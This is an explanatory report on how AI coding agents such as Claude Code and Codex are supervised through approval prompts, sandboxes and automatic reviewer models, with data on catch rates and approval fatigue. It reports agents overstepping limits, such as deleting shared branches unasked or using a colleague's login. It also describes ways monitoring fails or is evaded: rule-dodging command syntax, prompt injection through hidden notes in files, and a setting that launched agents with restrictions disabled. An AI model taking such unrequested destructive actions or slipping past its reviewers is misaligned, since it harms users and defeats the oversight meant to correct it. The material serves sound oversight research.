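# Automatic or human steering of AI agents: when a machine should intervene and when a person should decide

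## What does it mean to steer an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools. It runs a command, edits a file or opens a web page, sees the result, and chooses its next action. Steering an agent means changing what it does next, by blocking an action, correcting a mistake, rolling back a change, redirecting the work or stopping it. The agent's supervisor is the person or program that watches it and can do these things. A supervising program is often a second AI model, and it acts without asking anyone.

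Most of the detailed public accounts of steering concern coding agents (which write and run software on a programmer's computer), especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Because both companies sell these agents, their documents are a good guide to how steering works but a less reliable one to its effectiveness.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model, which can only produce text, and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness and which does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the text so far, and sends all of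 it back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. The agent's trajectory is the accumulated record of instructions, reasoning, actions and results, in order.

A programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions, stores some branches on the programmer's own machine and others on a server that the whole team shares. The model requests a list of the branches on the server, and the harness fetches it. The model then picks out the names that fit a pattern and requests a command to delete them. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the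 branches on their own machine. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but took an initiative the user had not intended.

In this story, every branch still exists after the model writes the delete command, and the branches disappear only when the harness runs it. So a supervisor can steer a running agent in two ways. It can stop the harness from carrying out a request, or it can change the text that the model reads on its next pass.

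### The points at which steering can happen

The user can first steer an agent before it has done anything, by deciding what it may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the options for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent stops for permission before most file edits, shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) and network access. In plan mode, it explores and writes a proposal without changing the source files, and the user can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor, or send the agent back with comments. If the plan included "delete 23 branches on the server", the programmer could easily explain that she meant the branches on her laptop. At this stage the program mostly enforces the user's settings, though it can also tighten them. When a user switches to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, Claude Code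 suspends any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

A person can also steer an agent just before a particular action by answering an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that action. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the prompt shows a short description and the command itself. "Yes" allows this one action, while "Yes, and don't ask again" can create a lasting rule that allows that kind of command in that project. A "No" without a comment ends the agent's turn. If the person types a comment with the "No", the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues from there. The programmer could refuse the deletion and add "local ones only, and show me the list first", which would block the command and redirect the agent.

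An automatic reviewer is a separate model that works at the same point, allowing or blocking a proposed action in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex the same actions need approval as before, and only the approver changes. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Claude Code has a similar arrangement, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

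A person can also steer an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to do this. Pressing Escape cancels the running command and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. If the person types a correction without pressing Escape, the agent finishes the calls it has under way and reads the message before its next step. If the agent is already deleting the branches, only pressing Escape might save some of them.

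Programs can make mid-task corrections too. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor for teams of cooperating agents. A simple filter, which doesn't use a language model, watches for explicit errors, repetitive or wasteful behaviour, and tool results too long for the agent to handle well. A language model reviews the situation only when the filter detects one of these. It can then let the agent continue, add a hint to the latest result, replace the result with a corrected version, or call on another agent to check the facts. Replacing the result gives the supervisor considerable power, because the agent then acts on information the supervisor wrote. In the branch example, suppose the server rejects the deletion because some branches are protected, and the agent keeps trying small variations of the command. Such a filter could detect the error or the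 loop, and the supervisor could add a hint that the user probably doesn't want to lose a protected branch.

At this point, another program in Anthropic's Claude Code scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has hidden in them to divert the agent from its user's task. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning, which the agent reads along with the result.

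The last form of steering is review after the fact, in which a person reads the changes and keeps or reverses them. A program can do some of the reading. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* covers automatic review of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the shared code. A program can also make changes easy to reverse. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version.

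Those copies do not cover changes that the agent makes through shell commands, or changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems. Deleting a branch on the server is a shell command that changes a remote system, so the copies cannot restore it. The programmer could learn from a later review what she had lost, but she could recover the branch only if somebody still had a copy of it. For actions of this type, most of the useful steering has to happen before the command runs.

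### Degrees of automation

The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A job like tidying up branches contains several functions, and someone can automate one without automating the rest, so a system can be partly automatic.

The standard way to divide the functions that can be automated comes from research on how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

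Gathering information about the branches means listing them with their authors and the dates of their last changes. Analysis means working out which ones are old, which isn't obvious, because "old" could mean untouched for six months or already merged into the main code. Then the programmer or the agent has to choose which branches to delete, and one of them has to run the command. The programmer might hand over the first two functions and keep the choice, so that the agent produces a table and she ticks the rows. The agent might choose and wait for her confirmation. It might delete the branches unless she objects within ten minutes, or delete them and tell her afterwards. These options automate the decision to different degrees, while the gathering and analysis stay the same.

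Supervision splits up in the same way. With an approval prompt, the program gathers the information (it displays the command) and carries out the decision, while the person analyzes the information and decides. An automatic reviewer does all four for most of the actions that reach it. Designers could probably make more use of arrangements between these two. For instance, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and shows the result to the reviewing model. A person deciding on the branch deletion might gain more from a similar check, showing who last changed each branch and whether its contents exist elsewhere, than from any change in who gives the approval.

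Single scales of automation are older and still popular. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. For agents, it adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues that names each level after the user's role. These roles include an operator, who directs every action; a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent; a consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads; and an approver, who hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires approval. The labels are handy, but a single level cannot describe the programmer's role, which could easily change from consultant on what "old" means to approver of the deletion within five minutes.

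The choice of what to automate also changes the person's job. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they proposed judging designs first by how they affect people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. A programmer who deletes branches by hand has to look at each name as she types it. If an agent does the typing, she reads prompts instead, and if a reviewer takes over the prompts, she sees at most a list of refusals.

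### Rules, sandboxes and judgement

Automatic supervisors come in two broad types, which fail in different ways. The first is a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow a type of command, refuse it, or make the program ask first. The program checks these rules against the command as written, so a rule can miss a different command with the same effect. For example, a rule against git's "--delete" option would miss a colon before the branch name, which also deletes the branch. A rule against all commands that send changes to the server would catch both, but it would also catch the programmer's routine updates.

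A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes it as a set of limits that the user controls and the program enforces. An agent without network access cannot delete anything on a server, however it words the command, but it also cannot do any legitimate work there. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox can also leave some tools uncovered. In January 2026, Bolin noted that the Codex sandbox applied only to the command-running tool that came with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

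Model-based judgement is meant to account for the user's intent. An automatic reviewer can compare the request "clean up old branches" with a command that deletes branches from a shared server, and block the command because the request never mentioned the server. If the user had named the branches and asked for their removal from the server, the same reviewer could allow the identical command, whereas a rule that checks only the command's text must treat both cases the same way.

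The drawback is that nobody can be certain what the reviewer will do. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" (that is, send nothing to the server), the reviewer treats this as a boundary and blocks matching actions. But it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at every check, and when a long conversation outgrows the model's capacity, the program condenses it and may remove the message that set the boundary. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a rule. The company has also tried to give its reviewer some firm prohibitions, such as never approving the transfer of secrets to an outside destination, but a model still has to recognise that a given command would do that.

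In practice, products combine these controls. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex does this. Most actions run inside the sandbox without review, an automatic reviewer checks those that would cross the sandbox's boundary, and if the agent finds no safer way around a refusal, the case goes to a person. The branch deletion needs the network, so it would go to the reviewer. The reviewer would never see an agent wrecking files inside the project folder, because that crosses no boundary.

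### Counting a supervisor's errors

A supervisor, human or not, can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. The catch rate is the number of harmful actions it stops divided by all the harmful actions the agent proposes. The remainder is the miss rate, or false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the number of harmless actions it blocks divided by all the harmless ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones, and compare two invented supervisors:

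| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions it stops (of 20) | 14 | 19 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 95% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 5% |
| Harmless actions it blocks (of 1,000) | 5 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 10% |
| All blocks | 19 | 119 |
| Share of blocks that stop real harm | 74% | 16% |

The strict supervisor has a much higher catch rate. But harmful actions are rare in this example, so its 10% false-positive rate means that five out of six of its blocks are mistaken.

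How much mistaken blocks matter depends on what happens next. If the agent finds another way to do the job, a mistaken block only wastes a little time. The system can also escalate, passing the decision to a person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, while Codex ends the agent's turn after three in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Suppose the strict supervisor escalates every block. The person then has 119 questions to answer, 100 of them about harmless actions. If she grows careless from answering so many (approval fatigue) and refuses only 12 of the 19 harmful actions she sees, she and the supervisor together stop 12 out of 20, a catch rate of 60%, which is lower than the lenient supervisor would have achieved alone.

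These rates also depend on who sorted the actions into harmful and harmless. The command that deletes the branches is the same whether or not the programmer wanted them gone, and sometimes only she knows whether she did.

A person mainly contributes knowledge that may not appear in the agent's trajectory. She may know that one of the branches the agent is about to delete belongs to a colleague on leave, or that the team agreed on Friday to delete them all. She also has the authority to approve the deletion, whereas a program can only estimate whether she would. But she can't review every command carefully through a long afternoon's work. A program can read the four-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, at any hour, though it will make some mistakes of its own. Anthropic continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when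 it made automatic review the default.

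## How often do people catch an agent's harmful actions?

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

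Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that each side caught and the other missed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
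| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the program would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the program alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to read every prompt in 1,053 sessions. People refused 15% of the commands that the program blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some harmful commands were hard for both to detect.

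Giving the person the last word would have been much worse. If every block had gone to someone who answered as these testers did, people would have waved through 800 of the 937 commands that the program had stopped. (Someone who knew that the program had objected would presumably look harder.)

The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat.

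### How far to trust the 13.6%

The figure may well understate how well people can catch harmful actions, because the testers risked none of their own files when they approved a destructive command. On the other hand, they knew someone was assessing them, which probably made them more careful than a programmer working alone.

The experiment also tested only one kind of danger, a single command that could be recognized as dangerous from the command itself. This test probably favors a program that compares commands with the user's request, and it gives people no chance to use what only they know. The result has little bearing on cases like the branch deletion, where the harm depends on what the user meant.

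Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers or the automatic reviewer refused harmless ones during the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The automatic reviewer almost certainly didn't do that, since Anthropic had reported in March that the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own traffic. But the published figures don't show whether the testers who refused could tell harmful commands from harmless ones or just refused a lot.

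Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's Cat Wu on his weblog as saying, before the figures came out, that for the main categories of risk "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 14% and 89% is probably too wide for any of these objections to explain fully. But Wu's comparison is with the average reviewer, and in March Anthropic itself wrote that for users who approve every action carefully, automatic review was "arguably a regression". The experiment measured how people typically answer prompts, so it doesn't show how well a careful person can answer them.

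### What people do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (its March figure was 93%), and takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If 2% of its proposals were harmful, a perfect supervisor would still approve 98%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the actions that reach it, but this does not show that it is more careless than Claude Code's users.

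Many users turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Some 62% of users had at some time either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

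Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python". They also found a settings file that always let Codex launch another Codex with its restrictions disabled.

The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". Approving that routine-looking command authorises whatever code the script contains.

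Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automatic review. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

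### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read some of what it shows them.

People probably miss harmful actions partly because of what approval requests contain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products present these requests. Plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while a raw command on a single line, by far the most common type, carries the least.

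Approving a plan and approving a command also require different knowledge. For a plan, the user has to judge whether it matches what she wanted, which she knows best. For a command, she mostly has to judge whether it is safe, which may depend on an obscure option or on a script she has never opened. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about these decisions. The practitioners said they considered an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. A line of shell code shows little of this. A plan also comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a command may interrupt her in the middle of something else.

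It is unknown how often people catch dangerous plans, because Anthropic planted dangerous steps in prompts but not in plans. Sending a plan back is a normal part of drafting, so the 39% of plans that people rejected presumably include many that were harmless but not what the user had in mind. Still, the contrast between plans and prompts suggests that people give real thought to questions about what they want, and much less to whether one more command is safe.

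Salerno and colleagues warn, based on their study, that a permission system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. For example, a user might approve the same sort of command thirty times but stop reading after the tenth, and a program that learns from her answers could wrongly infer that she trusts such commands.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the carelessness that comes from answering many prompts, covers at least two processes, and a third effect often accompanies them.

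Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A user reads the first approval prompt of the day properly, but by the fortieth she recognises the box and approves it without reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People use the fast kind for routine decisions and do not easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task. An agent's user is also trying to finish her own work while checking the agent's.

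Declining vigilance is a different problem from habituation. People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them over time, even if they are trying hard and the display keeps changing. Making each prompt look different might reduce habituation, but it would not restore a tired person's attention.

The third effect is that people tend to miss rare targets, and this can happen even before they tire. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

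Anthropic's figures suggest that tiredness explains only a small share of the misses. Even early in a session, testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had all kept up the early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline over a session explains only about 36 of the 910 misses. The rest must come from something present from the start, such as the rarity of danger, habits from years of clicking through dialog boxes, the lack of stakes, or commands the testers couldn't interpret. Shorter sessions would help somewhat but leave most of the problem in place.

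*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from the industry's own evidence that oversight of each action "is already showing strain". It cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Independent experiments

Researchers outside Anthropic have reported catch rates from under 10% to about 75%. The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the differences between them are informative.

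The lowest figures come from people being deceived by a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants ordinary tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs. An attack had corrupted the agent in each scenario, for instance through a hidden note in one CV that skewed the ranking. The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. When participants had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, the rate was 8.6%. They weren't answering approval prompts, and nobody had told them to look for attacks, so this is closer to a measure of spontaneous suspicion than to a catch rate for someone assigned to supervise the agent.

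Li and colleagues also tried stronger warnings. A permanent reminder beside the agent's replies raised the share who noticed the attack to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the comparison is uncertain. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. In a web-search task, the share who noticed rose from about 10% to 50%, but in a travel-booking task, where checking meant comparing prices and itineraries, it rose only from 8% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more.

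People do better when they know that checking is part of the job, but they sometimes misjudge how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

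In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness explains little of this. Often they checked the wrong thing. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a related difficulty in a small study of people judging agents' completed work. Better displays of what the agent had done helped them find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

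Dissanayake and colleagues also have some evidence that caution wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may not replicate, but it is consistent with a single success being enough to restore trust.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants did eight tasks on their own and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, doing eight others. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people avoided the manipulation better when overseeing the agent than when doing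 the tasks themselves, although overseeing narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

The experiments closest to everyday approval prompts also had better results than Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

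However, the actions were much milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some of the approvals were probably deliberate. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed. Only 21% allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of the actions.

In a second group, Yan had a model approve the safest-looking actions and pass the rest to the participant. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions and only three others. Participants still approved the unrequested ones 46% of the time, slightly more often than the people who saw everything. This counts against the idea that rarity explains most misses, because 70% of the actions these participants saw were unrequested. It also shows that escalating an action to a person does not ensure that they will reject it when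 they should. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words as before, and simply being asked to decide apparently did not make participants more wary.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt shows. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

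Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them malicious, with 20 people using each version of the prompt. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action caught 45% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. Volunteers caught 76% with the last version, which gave the same facts as the log but also explained how they were connected ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"). The last increase could be due to chance because the groups were small, but the overall improvement is large. However, approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%.

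So the catch rate depends heavily on what people can see, and a supervisor who sees only a line of shell code is working under nearly the worst conditions. The gain from the better prompt may not last through a normal working day. Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk where violations are rare. People also took longer to answer the better prompt, with a median of 33 seconds against 16 for the short description. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts would take nearly half an hour.

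## How does an automatic reviewer decide what to block, and what does it miss?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the decision of a second AI model. This reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

### One command, from request to verdict

Suppose the programmer has auto mode on when she tells the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent starts by listing them. Claude Code first checks each proposed action against the user's rules. If no rule applies, read-only actions go ahead, so the listing runs. Edits to most files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, and reviewing each one would slow routine work.

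The command to delete branches from the server fits neither exemption, so it goes to the reviewer. The reviewer starts with a quick check, answering only "block" or "allow", and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the command runs. Otherwise, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slow one adds little computation overall.

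Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge a command by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to consider the script's contents. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then asks whether the user authorised it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the block list includes production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite the history on a shared server), and deleting a lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The last item seems to cover the branches. The lists change often, and sometimes become less strict. In March, sending changes straight to a project's main branch was an example of what to block, but the defaults now allow it.

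When the reviewer blocks the command, the agent receives a reason, now usually just the name of the matching rule, and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. It might then delete only the local branches, or ask the programmer. She can also open a list of recent blocks and approve one so the agent can retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action.

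In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions, to stop an agent that kept trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Anthropic says that in the current version, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This change wastes fewer overnight jobs but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

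### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions from the reviewer.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because they might persuade it. An agent could write "the user already agreed to this" before deleting the branches, and a reviewer that read the sentence might accept the claim. Anthropic also withholds the results because prompt injections come from web pages and files, and hidden instructions can't mislead a reviewer that never reads them. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but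 blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A reviewer that doesn't see the results the agent receives often can't check a fact. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the owner's name may appear only in one of those results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect of withholding results with nine models and a common review procedure. Even when the request stated clearly which jobs the agent could cancel, reviewers without the results approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% for reviewers with them. The researchers put no hostile text into the reviewers' material, so the experiment doesn't measure how well withholding results protects a reviewer from such text.

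Other companies let their reviewers see more. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex reads the results of actions and the agent's messages to the user, though not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, lets its reviewer open files. According to Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, this lets it inspect a script before the agent runs it. Both reviewers have more facts, but they also read more text that an attacker or the agent could have written. Claude Code sometimes avoids this tradeoff by looking up a fact itself, such as whether a push's destination is public, and passing only that fact to the reviewer.

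### How the two checks trade one error for another

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for both checks together:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 from employees' sessions) | about 850 (8.5%) | about 40 (0.4%) |
| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

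The reasoned check reviews only the actions that the quick check flagged. It can release those actions but can't catch any that the quick check missed, so adding it can only reduce mistaken blocks and increase misses. In this test, it cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms but also released roughly five of the 52 overreaching actions.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. The quick check alone would stop about nine of the harmful actions but also block 850 harmless ones. Both checks together would stop about eight harmful actions and block 40 harmless ones. Using only the quick check would therefore stop about one more harmful action but block about 800 more harmless ones. With one in twelve of its harmless actions refused, the agent would also struggle to finish a long task,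 and its user might well turn the reviewer off.

The 17% is very uncertain. It presumably means nine misses out of 52, and if the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) But the cases were not a random sample. They came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick check, and testing on cases used for tuning tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

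With the published rates, a catch rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it is possible to estimate how many blocks are false alarms. This requires an assumption about how often agents propose harmful actions. For 100,000 actions that reach the reviewer:

| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
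| 1 in 100 | 830 of 1,000 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 of 100 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 400 | 98% |

No single row is right for every user. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a model continue each one towards a situation that invited an agent to overreach. Agents overreached in 1% to 94% of the sessions, depending on the situation and the agent. When their own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, they used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. The situations were staged to tempt the agents, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but their variation makes a universal base rate unlikely.

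False alarms mainly burden the people who review blocked actions. In the case shown in the middle row of the table, a security team reading the log would find nearly five false alarms for each real danger. A programmer who approves blocked actions from the list would usually be right, which is how approval fatigue starts.

### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the agent proposes a force push, and the reviewer treats the request as consent to overwrite the history. In other cases, the user approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer applies that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

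According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's message clears a block only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user grants a standing one. These rules describe what the reviewer should do, but a model still has to apply them to whatever the user typed.

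Two outside tests suggest that the reviewer often can't tell overreaching actions from legitimate ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in April with 128 requests that stated a clear goal but were deliberately vague about limits, such as which items the agent could touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Only 160 of them reached the reviewer, which missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. The other 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. Including those, the miss rate was 81%. Such edits can overreach because a file in the folder can control something elsewhere, and agents sometimes edited such a file when the command they expected to use was unavailable.

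Ji and colleagues put the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% down to a different workload and don't regard it as a contradiction. In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and two other products:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

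Each reviewer judged its own agent's proposals, so the columns can't be used to rank the reviewers. Each blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at rates so similar that chance could explain the difference. These requests therefore provide no good evidence that any of the three could tell the two kinds of action apart.

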